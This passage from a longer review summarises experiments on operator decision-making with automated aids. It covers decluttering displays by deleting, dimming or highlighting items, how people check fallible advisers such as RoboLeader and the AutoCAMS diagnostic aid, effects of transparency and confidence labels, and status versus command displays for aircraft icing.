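Extra information can also improve decisions, as experiments with weather forecasts have shown. In 2013 Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told a meeting of meteorologists that 61 models of a storm track did not help him, and asked for "less data and more decision-level information". LeClerc (2014) quotes him in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, then tests whether the public can use an added estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. Non-experts consistently made better decisions with the estimate than without it, although some ways of expressing it worked better than others. *The Advantage of Numeric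 Uncertainty Information For Decision-Making With Two Thresholds* (2022) also found a benefit in a harder choice, where participants could close a school, delay its opening or open it as usual.

In Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn (2009), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads against ice on a series of nights. Everyone saw the expected temperature. Some also saw the lower end of the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature, some saw both ends, and some saw the probability of freezing. Participants made more economically sound decisions when forecasts included such information, and 85% of those who could choose whether to use it did so. But people who could request any or all of these items did worse than the other groups given extra information. Most of them requested several kinds, though many narrowed their requests as they learned which were useful.

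This last arrangement is a form of on-demand access, and it gave people access to the most data. All the items described the same uncertainty in different ways, so a second or third added little but still took effort to interpret. A designer would probably have served these people better by showing them only one good measure.

Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025) studied how people decide when they have several forecasts of the same event, in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the capture game.

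### Naval officers whose data stopped arriving

*Communication Interrupt Effects on Tactical Decisions* (Feher, Callan and colleagues, 1990) describes four US Navy experiments on what happens when officers lose data they need. Each experiment had 12 to 32 experienced naval officers, who used a battle simulator to defend two aircraft carriers against a large bomber raid. The critical decision was when to launch fighters to intercept the bombers. The data links and voice radio worked throughout some runs and cut out for a third, half or two-thirds of the time in others.

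Officers with interrupted data launched significantly later during the first 30 minutes, and the delays were associated with worse results on other measures of performance. The interruptions seem to have aggravated an existing habit, because officers in the first experiment launched later than they should have even with complete and accurate data. Neither messages that arrived three to five minutes late nor false information mixed with true information had a significant effect.

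In the fourth experiment, officers with full communications had launched 83% of their fighters against an evenly spread raid after 60 minutes. Against a lopsided raid with interrupted communications, they had launched 67% or 62%, depending on which links failed. Because the raid and the communications changed together, missing data may account for only part of the drop.

Most officers kept watching a single map display even when it was out of date, and neglected other sources that could have supplied the missing information. They also tended to disregard contradictory information. The interruptions made their decisions slower and worse, but most officers did not realise how much, and they kept launching late after several runs with similar outcomes.

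Having less data made the route planners faster and the naval officers slower. This may be because only the officers could learn more by waiting. The route simulation paused until the participant chose, and no more data would come. The officers could expect the link to return and the bombers to appear on radar eventually, so it was tempting to wait until they were sure. Feher and colleagues describe them as needing confirmation of a threat before reacting. This suggests that hiding data temporarily can cause delays that deleting it permanently would not.

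### When less data helped and when it hurt

The amount of data predicts little by itself. Eight additional relevant reports did not help players in the capture game, but a single probability improved decisions about icy roads.

Removing data clearly improved decisions when people gave an item too much weight, as with the team names. It probably also helps when several items describe the same thing and people spend effort choosing between them. When people have to combine many reports under time pressure, removing most of the reports may not make decisions worse, because people were not benefiting from them. Even then, software that combined the reports correctly could do better than either the full or the reduced display.

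Giving people less data hurt their performance when the remaining data did not show which option was better, as with the coloured routes once the robot joined the team. It also hurt when a decision depended on the missing item and they could postpone it. The naval officers had other sources, but most kept looking at the map.

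## Experiments on removing, dimming and highlighting items on a display

A designer who knows which items matter least can delete them, dim them, or leave them alone and highlight the rest. Each method should shorten the operator's search for the items that matter. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, use a simple model to estimate search times. If a person inspects items one at a time until she finds her target, the search takes on average

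**a + nT/2**

where n is the number of other items, T is the time she needs to inspect and reject one, and a is the time she needs to confirm the target and respond. The 2 is there because on average she gets through half the items first. Warden and colleagues put T at 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for objects in a room. At 0.3 seconds per symbol, our air-defence operator would spend 45 seconds searching 300 symbols, and deleting 200 of them would save her 30 seconds.

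Dimming the same 200 symbols could save her as much time as deleting them. If she can tell dimmed symbols from bright ones at a glance, she can skip them without inspecting each one, and n falls to 100 even though all the symbols stay on the screen. Deletion is faster only to the extent that the dimmed symbols still distract her.

### Map layers that people can switch off

Yeh and Wickens (2001), in *Attentional Filtering in the Design of Electronic Map Displays*, tested these options on battlefield maps with five classes of information. In some conditions, all five classes stayed on the map but differed in colour or brightness. In others, participants could remove a class by pressing a key. The time they spent retrieving hidden information outweighed the benefit of a less cluttered map.

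The search model may explain this. On a colour-coded map, a user looking for roads can look only at the lines in the road colour. Switching off the other classes saves little time because it removes symbols the user was mostly skipping anyway, and the user still has to choose and press a key.

The case for deletion is strongest when a question concerns one class, such as how many tanks are in the north, because the person does not need anything she has switched off. It is much weaker when a question combines classes, such as which tank is nearest to a bridge. If the bridges are off, she has to either bring them back, which restores the clutter, or view the two layers in turn and remember where things were. Combined questions are the better test because they are usually closer to the decisions an operator makes. To judge whether a track is hostile, for example, she has to consider its speed,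 course and IFF reply together.

Student pilots answered questions about the airspace around them using a navigation database and a database of air hazards. Having to interact with the display in any way slowed them down, especially when a question involved both databases. They were also faster when a single map showed both databases than when each had its own map, despite the extra clutter.

Wickens, Kroft and Yeh (2000), in *Data Base Overlay in Electronic Map Design*, found that response times increased linearly with clutter on aviation and battlefield maps, as the search model predicts. Highlighting generally helped. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2024) note that laying one map over another makes it harder to concentrate on either, which may cancel the benefit of not having to look back and forth.

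Dimming can avoid much of this trade-off. In *The role of highlighting in visual search through maps* (Martens, Wickens and colleagues, 2004), participants dispatched vehicles to destinations on a map while the researchers varied the brightness of either the vehicles or the destinations. Dimming one class and keeping the other fairly bright worked best, both for questions about a single class and for questions that combined the two. The researchers concluded that a designer can declutter a display without erasing anything.

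These map studies mostly measured time in seconds, and the time taken by a key press matters less in a decision that takes ten minutes. Participants also knew which kinds of information existed, so they knew what to ask for, but an operator whose software hides individual tracks doesn't have that advantage.

### Dimming aircraft that an algorithm rates less threatening

St John and colleagues had 27 experienced US Navy users monitor a crowded airspace in a realistic simulation and carry out defensive responses against significant threats. An algorithm continuously rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones.

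Users' responses to threatening aircraft were 25% more timely with the decluttered display than with a display without decluttering. The benefit was largest for threats towards the edges of the display, where an operator is presumably most likely to miss them. Of the 27 users, 25 preferred the decluttered display. Dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be significant threats.

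The aircraft in this experiment never left the screen, so the result does not support removing low-threat aircraft altogether. According to St John and colleagues, the users distrusted the algorithm's ratings to an appropriate degree and spot-checked them. They could do so only because they could still see the aircraft that the algorithm had rated as harmless.

Two explanations fit the overall result that the users' judgements hardly changed. The algorithm may rarely have dimmed an aircraft that the users would have considered a threat, or it may sometimes have done so and the users caught the mistake. Deleting the aircraft instead of dimming them would have done little harm in the first case, but in the second it would have removed the evidence the users needed to catch the mistake.

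The spot-checking may also depend on experience with the software. These users knew air defence well but were new to the aid, so they had good reason to be suspicious of it. An operator who has seen the algorithm be right for six months may check the dimmed symbols less often, and dimming would then protect her less.

St John and colleagues suggest that the method could help in many other cluttered monitoring tasks, including air traffic management. Applying it there is not straightforward, because a threat rating can be given to one aircraft at a time, whereas a collision risk involves two. An aircraft that is irrelevant at its present height can become important when another starts to climb towards it. Controllers therefore often have to assess aircraft together, and an algorithm that rated each one separately could easily dim one of the two aircraft in a developing conflict.

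### Cutting a diagram down or highlighting part of it

Studies outside control rooms have come closer to directly comparing removal with highlighting. In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) gave people causal diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what, and asked them to pick the best advice for someone in a short story. In two experiments, some participants saw a full diagram and others saw only the part relevant to the question. In two later experiments, the relevant part appeared in orange within the full diagram. The table gives the share of correct answers.

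| Subject of the questions | Full diagram, then relevant part only | Full diagram, then relevant part highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Managing body weight | 68% → 84% | 62% → 76% |
| Twelve topics in health, money and everyday life | 60% → 73% | 65% → 81% |
| An invented dance contest between aliens | 63% → 81% | 56% → 62% (could be chance) |

On familiar subjects, highlighting helped about as much as removing items, and the full diagram without highlighting was no better than no diagram. In the alien contest, where nobody had prior knowledge, removing items clearly helped, but highlighting may not have. This could mean novices benefit more from removal than experienced people do, but the two sets of results come from separate experiments with different participants, so the difference is only suggestive.

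Selecting information also influenced people when there was no single right answer, even though the selected items were all true and relevant. One question was about a man who watches television and cooks at weekends, and the relevant part of the diagram was a chain from food advertisements to diet to weight. He could add vegetables to his recipes, which acts on his diet directly, or fast-forward through the commercials, which acts on an earlier cause. The share of participants who chose to act on his diet was 85% with the full diagram and 55% with only the chain in view. Highlighting the chain lowered the share by less, from 80% to 64%.

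Tintarev and Masthoff (2016), in *Effects of Individual Differences in Working Memory on Plan Presentational Choices*, used the same algorithm for hiding and highlighting. They showed 67 people recruited online a plan for delivering several objects by truck and aeroplane. When a participant selected an object, the software picked out the steps that involved it and the earlier steps those depended on. For one group it hid all the other steps, and for another it highlighted the chosen steps within the full plan. A third group saw the full plan without highlighting. All three groups also had to remember a list of words.

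The plain-plan group answered 5.7 of 10 questions correctly, the group with hidden steps 5.8 and the highlighting group 6.4. These differences could be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted for how many digits each person could hold in memory, the highlighting group scored significantly higher than the plain-plan group (6.6 against 5.2). The group with hidden steps (5.7) did not differ reliably from either.

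Tintarev and Masthoff write that highlighting works less well for people with poorer memory, but the coefficients they report imply that it helps them more. Highlighting would add about 2.7 correct answers for someone who can repeat five digits and about half an answer for someone who can repeat seven. They adjusted for memory only after the planned analysis had found no effect, so a new experiment would have to confirm the result.

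Neither study included a wrong selection. Kleinberg and Marsh knew the right answer to most questions when they cut the diagrams, and the delivery software followed dependencies in the plan. The studies measured the effort saved (S in the earlier formula, S > pL) but kept p, the chance of hiding something a person needed, close to zero.

In a laboratory experiment by Tintarev and Masthoff, 35 students judged whether statements about a plan were true. The plan highlighted either the relevant item, a different item (bananas when the statement was about grapes, for example), or nothing. Highlighting the relevant item made responses about 15% faster than no highlighting. Errors were rare, at 5% when the relevant item or nothing was highlighted and 8% when a different item was. Students made the most errors when a statement was true but the step that proved it was not highlighted. They had apparently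 learned to look at the highlighted part first, so they sometimes missed a visible step elsewhere in the plan.

### Arrows that point to the wrong object

Warden and colleagues tested a stronger form of guidance. They placed 48 objects made of toy bricks around a room and gave 56 students a headset that projects images onto the wearer's view. On each trial, a student studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then searched for the object. Depending on the condition, the headset showed an arrow pointing to the object, a small map marking its position, a picture of it that stayed in view, or no cue.

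The cues were always right for half the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the other half. The researchers warned the second group that the cues might not be fully reliable. When the cues were wrong, the target was missing from the room, and the arrow and the map indicated a similar object in its place. The correct response was to report the target missing.

| Cue | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when the cue was wrong |
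|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% |
| Picture of the target | 80% | 43% |

When wrong, the map did about as badly as the arrow. Every object in the room stayed visible, so guiding people's attention can produce overreliance even when the display hides nothing. The students who accepted a wrong arrow made a commission error that a closer look could have prevented.

But a closer look took time. Students who rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for those who accepted it. They also had to compare the object in front of them with a picture they had last seen at the start of the trial. Students with the picture cue could make the comparison directly, which is probably why they did better when the cue was wrong. The arrow condition thus removed from view the picture that students needed for cross-checking. Combining an arrow with a permanent picture might have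 kept much of the speed and prevented some of the errors, but the experiment did not test this.

The drop to 13% also overstates the effect of the arrow, because it is hard to notice that an object has been swapped for a near copy even without a cue. Warden and colleagues attribute most of the errors with wrong arrows to blind trust, since people without a cue made errors on only about 30% of trials. But that figure is an average over the unaided trials, and the error rate on swapped objects alone may well be higher.

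The unreliable arrow still helped overall. Students who used it were correct 76% of the time across ten right cues and two wrong ones (calculated from the table), compared with about 65% for students searching without help. Some students also trusted the cues too little. Those whose cues were always right had been told so and could have scored 100% by following them, but they averaged 92% even with the best cue.

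The value of guidance depends partly on how often it is right. In Conejo (1998), *The Effects of Highlighting, Validity, and Feature Type on Air-to-Ground Target Acquisition*, participants used a map to find targets in the view from an aircraft, and the map highlighted the correct target only 60% of the time. Correct highlighting did not significantly improve performance, and wrong highlighting worsened it. Conejo advised against highlighting targets unless the highlighting could be guaranteed to be accurate.

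Guidance can also cause omission errors. Warden and colleagues describe earlier work in which soldiers searched for enemy targets with a cue that was right 85% of the time. Showing the cue as an arrow in a headset, rather than on a hand-held display, helped them more when the cue was right and misled them more when it was wrong. Cues in the headset also made people less likely to detect more important threats that had no cue. For the operator on the ship, a bright marker on one aircraft could have some of the effect of dimming all the others.

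### Deletion, dimming and cueing when the algorithm is wrong

An operator can still catch an item that the algorithm wrongly dims or fails to highlight, but usually not one that it deletes. A strong cue may also lead people to act on the wrong item, as the arrow did.

The formula S > pL also applies to the choice between deleting and dimming. Here S is the extra effort that deleting saves compared with dimming, which the map studies suggest is small. The probability p is the chance that the algorithm demotes something important that the operator would have noticed if it were dimmed. Suppose the algorithm wrongly demotes a drone on one watch in 1,000, and operators notice 40% of dimmed drones. If missing a drone is a loss of 10,000 units, as in the earlier example, deleting instead of dimming adds an expected loss of 4 units per watch, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more than 4 units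 of effort per watch.

The 40% is invented, and a designer most needs to know the real share of wrongly dimmed items that operators notice. If they notice almost none, dimming is hardly safer than deletion, and the designer may as well delete the items to get a cleaner screen. But if operators notice most of them, deletion removes a lot of protection against the algorithm's errors and saves very little time.

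Measuring how the effects of deleting and dimming items differ would require an experiment in which the same algorithm, making the same errors, deletes items in one condition and dims them in the other. None of the experiments described here did this. St John and colleagues compared dimming with no decluttering, and the Navy experiment accompanying Feher's report compared two cutoffs and a standard display. Tintarev and Masthoff compared hiding with highlighting, but their algorithm made no errors.

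Such an experiment would have to report the wrongly demoted items separately, since a few misses barely change an average over hundreds of correct ratings. It would also need many trials or participants. Warden and colleagues had only two wrong trials per person for each cue, and an algorithm good enough for a warship should be wrong far less often than theirs. Without a way to recall hidden items, operators in the deletion condition would miss nearly all the wrongly demoted ones by design. Their response would still be informative, because people who know their screen is incomplete might search other sources for what is missing, or might keep watching the same map, like most of the naval officers whose data links failed.

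## Experiments on checking an automated adviser when data are missing or take effort to open

An operator can accept software's advice, reject it or check it first. To test how missing data affect this choice, researchers need an adviser that is sometimes wrong and an operator who can discover its errors. *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior* (Wright, 2016) describes two such experiments, in which participants saw different amounts of data about the routes a software agent recommended.

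### A convoy and an agent that was right two times in three

Each experiment had 60 participants, who supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated city. Icons on a map marked possible dangers such as dense fog, and a commander sent text messages confirming that a danger was real or reporting that it had passed. When the convoy approached a marked area, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a different route, which participants accepted or rejected. They also had to watch camera feeds for threats and answer the commander's questions.

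In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, an Army report on the same experiments, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) explain how participants could catch RoboLeader's mistakes. RoboLeader made 18 suggestions over three missions, and six were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from the commander's messages, such as a report that the fog ahead had cleared. Accepting a wrong suggestion was therefore overreliance.

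In the first experiment, the map showed dangers on the current route only, and the researchers told participants that the suggested route was at least as safe. In the second, the map showed dangers on both routes. Each experiment had three groups of 20. One group received only the suggestion, another also received RoboLeader's reason, and the third received the suggestion, the reason and the age of the information behind it. Each cell in the table gives the average with data about one route, then the average with data about both.

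| What RoboLeader provided | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 3.25 → 0.98 | 0.75 → 3.75 | 14.1 → 13.2 |
| Suggestion and reason | 1.15 → 0.90 | 0.93 → 3.80 | 15.9 → 13.3 |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 2.65 → 1.50 | 0.34 → 3.10 | 14.7 → 13.4 |

Among people who received only the suggestion, those with data about one route accepted more than half of the wrong suggestions, while those with data about both routes accepted about one in six. But the group with data about both routes also rejected five times as many correct suggestions, and it made no more correct decisions overall.

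The extra data may have made participants readier to reject advice without making them better at telling good advice from bad. A standard measure called sensitivity separates the two:

**d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)**

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who rejects right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. The averages in the first row give a rough d′ of 1.4 with data about one route and 1.5 with data about both, which are practically the same.

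The design may explain much of this. The second experiment showed two items about the suggested route for every one about the current route, which gave participants more grounds for rejecting the suggestion. In the first experiment they had little reason to refuse a detour they believed was at least as safe, so some of the wrong acceptances may have been a sensible way to avoid risk. Wright also did not randomly assign participants to the two amounts of data, which were tested in separate experiments, and RoboLeader's reasons were slightly more detailed in the second. Wright therefore advises interpreting the comparison cautiously.

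### When a reason can stand in for missing data

The evidence about RoboLeader's reasons is firmer because Wright randomly assigned participants to the three groups within each experiment. When participants had data about one route, adding a reason cut the number of wrong suggestions they accepted from 3.25 to 1.15 and hardly changed the number of right suggestions they rejected. By the same rough calculation, d′ rose from 1.4 to 2.3, so the reason helped these participants tell good advice from bad.

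The reason probably helped because it identified the danger that RoboLeader's advice was meant to avoid, so participants knew which of the commander's messages to compare it with. Without those messages, they could not have tested the reason.

When data about both routes were available, adding a reason barely changed wrong acceptances (0.98 without it and 0.90 with it). A designer who has to remove task data may therefore be able to limit the damage by showing the software's reasons, as long as operators keep some independent source to check them against.

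In the first experiment, adding the age of the information undid much of the benefit, and wrong acceptances rose again to 2.65. Wright had not told participants how to use the ages, and a four-hour-old report of fog, for example, is hard to interpret. She suspects that this ambiguity encouraged them to defer to RoboLeader. Consistent with her explanation, this group also rejected the fewest right suggestions and its d′ fell only to about 2.1, so participants seem to have become more willing to accept advice of any quality.

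People who saw less route data also tended to trust RoboLeader more. On a trust scale from 12 to 84, the groups that received only the suggestion rated it 58.6 with data about one route and 51.0 with data about both. The gap was similar for the groups that received the reason and the age of the information (61.6 and 52.0), but the smaller gap for those that received the reason without the age (54.4 and 51.8) could be due to chance. In Patton's ship-hunting task, by contrast, people used the aid more when the task was harder, but their trust hardly changed.

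Wright also asked questions during the missions to test situation awareness. Participants with data about both routes scored higher on comprehension when they received only the suggestion (14.8 against 10.9) and when they received the reason and age (15.2 against 11.3). They were no better at noticing what was around them. In the group that received the most explanation, they were worse at predicting what would happen next (2.0 against 8.1). Overall, participants with data about both routes didn't report a higher workload, but they took three to five seconds longer to decide.

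### A life-support system with readings that open for ten seconds

Wright's participants either had data about the suggested route on their map or could not get them. In AutoCAMS, a simulation that several research groups have used, all the data are available on demand, but operators must click to see them. The computer logs every click, so researchers can see what each person opened before deciding.

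The simulated system keeps the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity of the air in a spacecraft within limits. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, a warning light comes on and an automated aid gives a diagnosis. The operator can check it by clicking on a tank, flow meter or graph of recent values, which then shows its reading for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to check most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the operator also has to intervene in the system and watch what changes. The operator then sends a repair order.

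Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one earlier study with this task and 75% did in another. The 75% figure comes from Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), who give it as 74% in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They analysed data from 23 engineering students, whom they had warned that the aid could fail and told to cross-check.

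Students in this study opened, on average, only 60% of the readings they needed to check a diagnosis. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later caught its wrong diagnosis opened 89% of these readings, while those who later followed it opened 49%. When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, about 80% of the students who followed it had not opened all the readings they needed to check it.

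Bahner and colleagues also tested whether people learn from an aid's failures. During training, half the students experienced two faults that the aid failed to report. These students then watched the system more closely when no warning was on, and only 18% of them overlooked the first unreported fault in the test, compared with 80% of the other students. The other students had caught up by the second unreported fault. Experiencing the failures in training made no difference to how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Apparently it taught them not to rely on the absence of a warning, but they still trusted what the aid displayed.

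### Careful checking and wrong decisions

Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One worked without an aid, the second received a diagnosis, and the third received a diagnosis and a list of actions. The fourth had an aid that carried out the whole response once the student approved it. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses over about two hours and then a wrong one.

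While the aids were right, they raised the share of correct diagnoses from between 81% and 86% to almost 100%. Students checked far more carefully than in the earlier study, opening 93.5% of the necessary readings. This share did not fall over time, but students gradually stopped opening readings that were relevant but not necessary, which is a reasonable way to save effort.

Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed the wrong diagnosis. The fault was recognisable, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly. The numbers were similar for the three kinds of aid (six, seven and five students), but groups of 14 are too small to rule out a real difference. Pooled results from many experiments are a better guide to whether the kind of aid matters.

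In a final block without the aids, students were no worse at diagnosing faults than at the start. Students who had controlled the oxygen level by hand throughout became considerably better at controlling it during a fault, while those whose aid had controlled it for them became slightly worse. This suggests that when people return to manual work, their performance suffers mainly on the part of the task that had been automated.

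### Three routes to a wrong decision

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. The other 7 had not opened them all. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, presumably because they noticed that something didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no more time on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

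Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 88 students and the most automated aid, to find out what people had taken in. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student responded to the wrong diagnosis, then asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid's wrong diagnosis.

| Route to the error | What the student did | Students |
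|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Left at least one necessary reading unopened | 6 |
| Looking without taking it in | Opened every necessary reading but could not report correctly what it showed | 4 |
| Discounting | Opened every necessary reading, reported the contradiction and followed the aid anyway | 1 |

Three of the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in said that the nitrogen flow had been normal. It had been much lower, but they would have seen a normal flow if the aid had been right. The student who discounted the evidence could not clearly explain why. By comparison, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

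These are small numbers. The students also answered the questions after making their decision, so some may have briefly noticed the low flow and then misremembered it to fit the order they had just sent. Either way, they had the contradictory data in front of them and did not act on it.

Putting hidden data back on the screen directly addresses only the errors that come from not looking at it. If every student in the first experiment had seen every necessary reading, but read no more attentively than before, this could have prevented at most 7 of the 18 errors. In the study by Bahner and colleagues, where most people had left readings unopened, the same change could have prevented up to about four-fifths of the errors. Restoring data therefore has more potential to help when operators are failing to look than when they are failing to take in what they see.

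This limits how far the earlier calculations apply. In the two-readings example, the second reading lets the operator catch 64% of the software's errors, but only if she takes in both readings every time.

A permanent display might also help some people who look at the data without taking it in. To check certain diagnoses in AutoCAMS, an operator has to compare two readings, each of which disappears after ten seconds. One of the four students had opened both readings but could not recall how they related. The readings might have been easier to compare side by side on a permanent display. None of these AutoCAMS experiments tested this, because operators always had to click to see the readings.

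### When people make the effort to check

People check less when checking takes more work. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system. The students with the most automated aid were the least thorough on the hardest faults. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions.

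Skipping a check is not always a mistake. It is worth making only if

**e × r × L > C**

where e is the chance that the advice is wrong, r is the chance that the check would reveal this, L is the loss from following wrong advice and C is the cost of the check. In that experiment, the aid was wrong once in 19 diagnoses. If the only cost of a wrong repair order had been the 60 seconds that a repair takes, even a perfect check would have saved about three seconds per fault on average. Opening two readings takes longer than that. The students therefore checked more than they needed to if they only wanted to save time, probably because the researchers had told them to. In a real spacecraft, L would be vastly larger and the same checks would easily be worth making.

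The formula also suggests that operators could be encouraged to check by making sure that skipping the check saves no time. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Lorenz and others that used a similar task. One aid recommended actions for the operator to carry out, while another carried them out itself unless the operator vetoed them within a fixed interval. People with the second aid spent more time cross-checking, perhaps because they had to wait anyway. But the two groups were also under different time pressure, so this explanation is uncertain.

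Students who saw the aid make a mistake early were much less likely to follow a later one. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, the aid gave half the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. Among students in the long version of the session, those who saw the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings and the others opened 92.0%. After the early failure, students' trust in the aid slowly recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking, so a questionnaire about trust would not have shown the lasting change in their behaviour.

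Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic, concluding that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and that it affects experts as well as beginners. The AutoCAMS results don't necessarily contradict this, because 2 of the 44 students still followed the aid despite their earlier experience. The effect of experiencing a failure also seems specific to the kind of failure, since students who had experienced unreported faults later accepted a wrong diagnosis as often as the others. The experiment lasted hours, while an operator may go months without seeing a failure.

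Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes experiments in which online workers solved mazes with an AI's help. A bonus for correct solutions reduced overreliance, as the formula predicts when L rises. When workers could give up some pay to get help, they valued the AI more on harder mazes and valued a highlighted path more than turn-by-turn directions.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people can check too little and still underuse good advice. Participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also adjusted their answers to the AI's predictions less than they should have, largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Making such people more suspicious of the AI could increase their effort but would probably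 lead them to use its predictions even less.

People can also check an automated adviser less as they keep using it. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students cut back only on readings they did not strictly need, but some people may go further. MIT News reports a 2026 study in which people used chatbots to judge whether news was true. About a fifth of them gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. An average over all participants could hide this shift.

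Some people follow bad advice even when they can check it at a glance. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, asked 36 students to classify shapes as circles or ellipses, with the shape and the aid's suggestion both in view. Students responded more slowly when the suggestion was wrong, so many probably noticed a conflict. But four were wrong more than half the time when the more reliable aid gave a wrong suggestion about a difficult shape. The researchers excluded these four for not engaging with the task. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how efficiently people process information, but a study of overreliance would need to keep them, because inattentive operators are part of the problem being measured.

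### Showing how the adviser reached its answer

Showing an adviser's reasons should make its advice easier to check, because the operator can look for the faulty step without redoing the whole calculation. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 participants in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*. On each of 120 missions, an aid recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles, and participants accepted the recommendation or chose the other vehicle. To decide, they compared the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, which could change with conditions such as thunderstorms.

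All participants saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle. Half also saw which conditions the aid had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. If the aid had left out a thunderstorm, for example, the storm's symbol appeared on the map but not in the aid's calculation.

The more detailed display raised the hit rate from .88 to .94. A hit meant both accepting a correct recommendation and correctly judging whether the aid's information was accurate. The average time for a correct decision also fell, from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds.

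But the extra detail did not help people reject wrong recommendations. When the aid was 90% reliable, participants rejected 65% of wrong recommendations with the detailed display and 67% with the simpler one. They rejected 76% with the detailed display when the aid was less reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the details less closely when the aid was more reliable, but they did not record where participants looked. Some participants may instead have studied the details and misunderstood them.

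*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a similar experiment with 131 students and an aid that was right 75% of the time. As before, showing how the aid calculated its scores increased acceptance of correct advice but did not change rejection of wrong advice. Sensitivity increased, and so did the students' general tendency to agree with the aid. If following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting correct advice, higher overall accuracy may be misleading, because the display has not reduced the most harmful errors.

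These results seem to conflict with Wright's first experiment, in which reasons greatly reduced the number of wrong suggestions people accepted. This may be because the vehicle tasks always showed the relevant conditions on the map. Wright's second experiment likewise always showed data about both routes, and reasons did little to prevent wrong acceptances in it either. Reasons may help people catch errors mainly when they make up for something the display lacks. But the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure, and the simpler display in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment already contained part of the aid's reasoning.

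The 2024 experiment also gave about half the students a confidence label for each recommendation. Recommendations labelled "highly confident" were right about 90% of the time, and those labelled "somewhat confident" about 60%. Students rejected more advice, both good and bad, when the label showed lower confidence, and the labels brought no overall benefit. Like the extra route data in Wright's experiments, the labels changed how willing people were to reject advice without changing how well they could judge when to reject it.

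Information about an adviser's quality can matter more when the adviser is poor. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to tell truth from lies with an AI's help. When they were not told that the AI was poor, they did worse than they would have done alone, partly because they expected too much of it. Telling them how well it performed brought them back to the level they would have reached alone. A high-quality AI helped them whether or not they knew how good it was. All participants could read the transcripts, so access to the raw data was not enough to protect them from a poor adviser.

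## Experiments comparing automated information with automated decisions and actions

Researchers compare automation at different stages by giving people the same task and varying what the software does. One group might get an assessment of the situation, another a recommended action, and a third software that acts unless somebody stops it. Often another group works without the software. The software usually works correctly long enough for people to get used to it, and then it fails.

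An automated aid can fail in two ways. If it gives a wrong output, the operator has to notice the error, and researchers count how often she follows the wrong output. If it breaks down completely, she knows she must work without it, and researchers measure how well she does the task by hand, which is called return-to-manual performance. These two measures can give different results. In the AutoCAMS experiment by Manzey and colleagues, about the same number of students followed the wrong diagnosis with each kind of aid, but those whose aid had controlled the oxygen for them later got slightly worse at controlling it by hand.

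### Telling pilots where the ice is or what to do about it

Crocoll and Coury made an early comparison in *Status or recommendation* (1990), using a simulated air-defence task. The aid could give participants the identity of an aircraft, a recommendation about engaging it, or both. Each helped when it was right, but a wrong recommendation harmed performance more than a wrong identification.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001) reports a similar pattern among professional pilots. Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, in which the iced surface suddenly loses lift. The pilot needs to know which surface is affected because wing and tail stalls require nearly opposite recovery actions. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 simulated landing approaches, eight with wing ice, eight with tail ice and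 four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The aids were right 70% of the time.

Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, give the stall rates without separating the two displays. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% of the time with accurate information and 89% of the time with inaccurate information. An aid reduces stalls overall only if its reliability is above

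**(W − M) / (W − A)**

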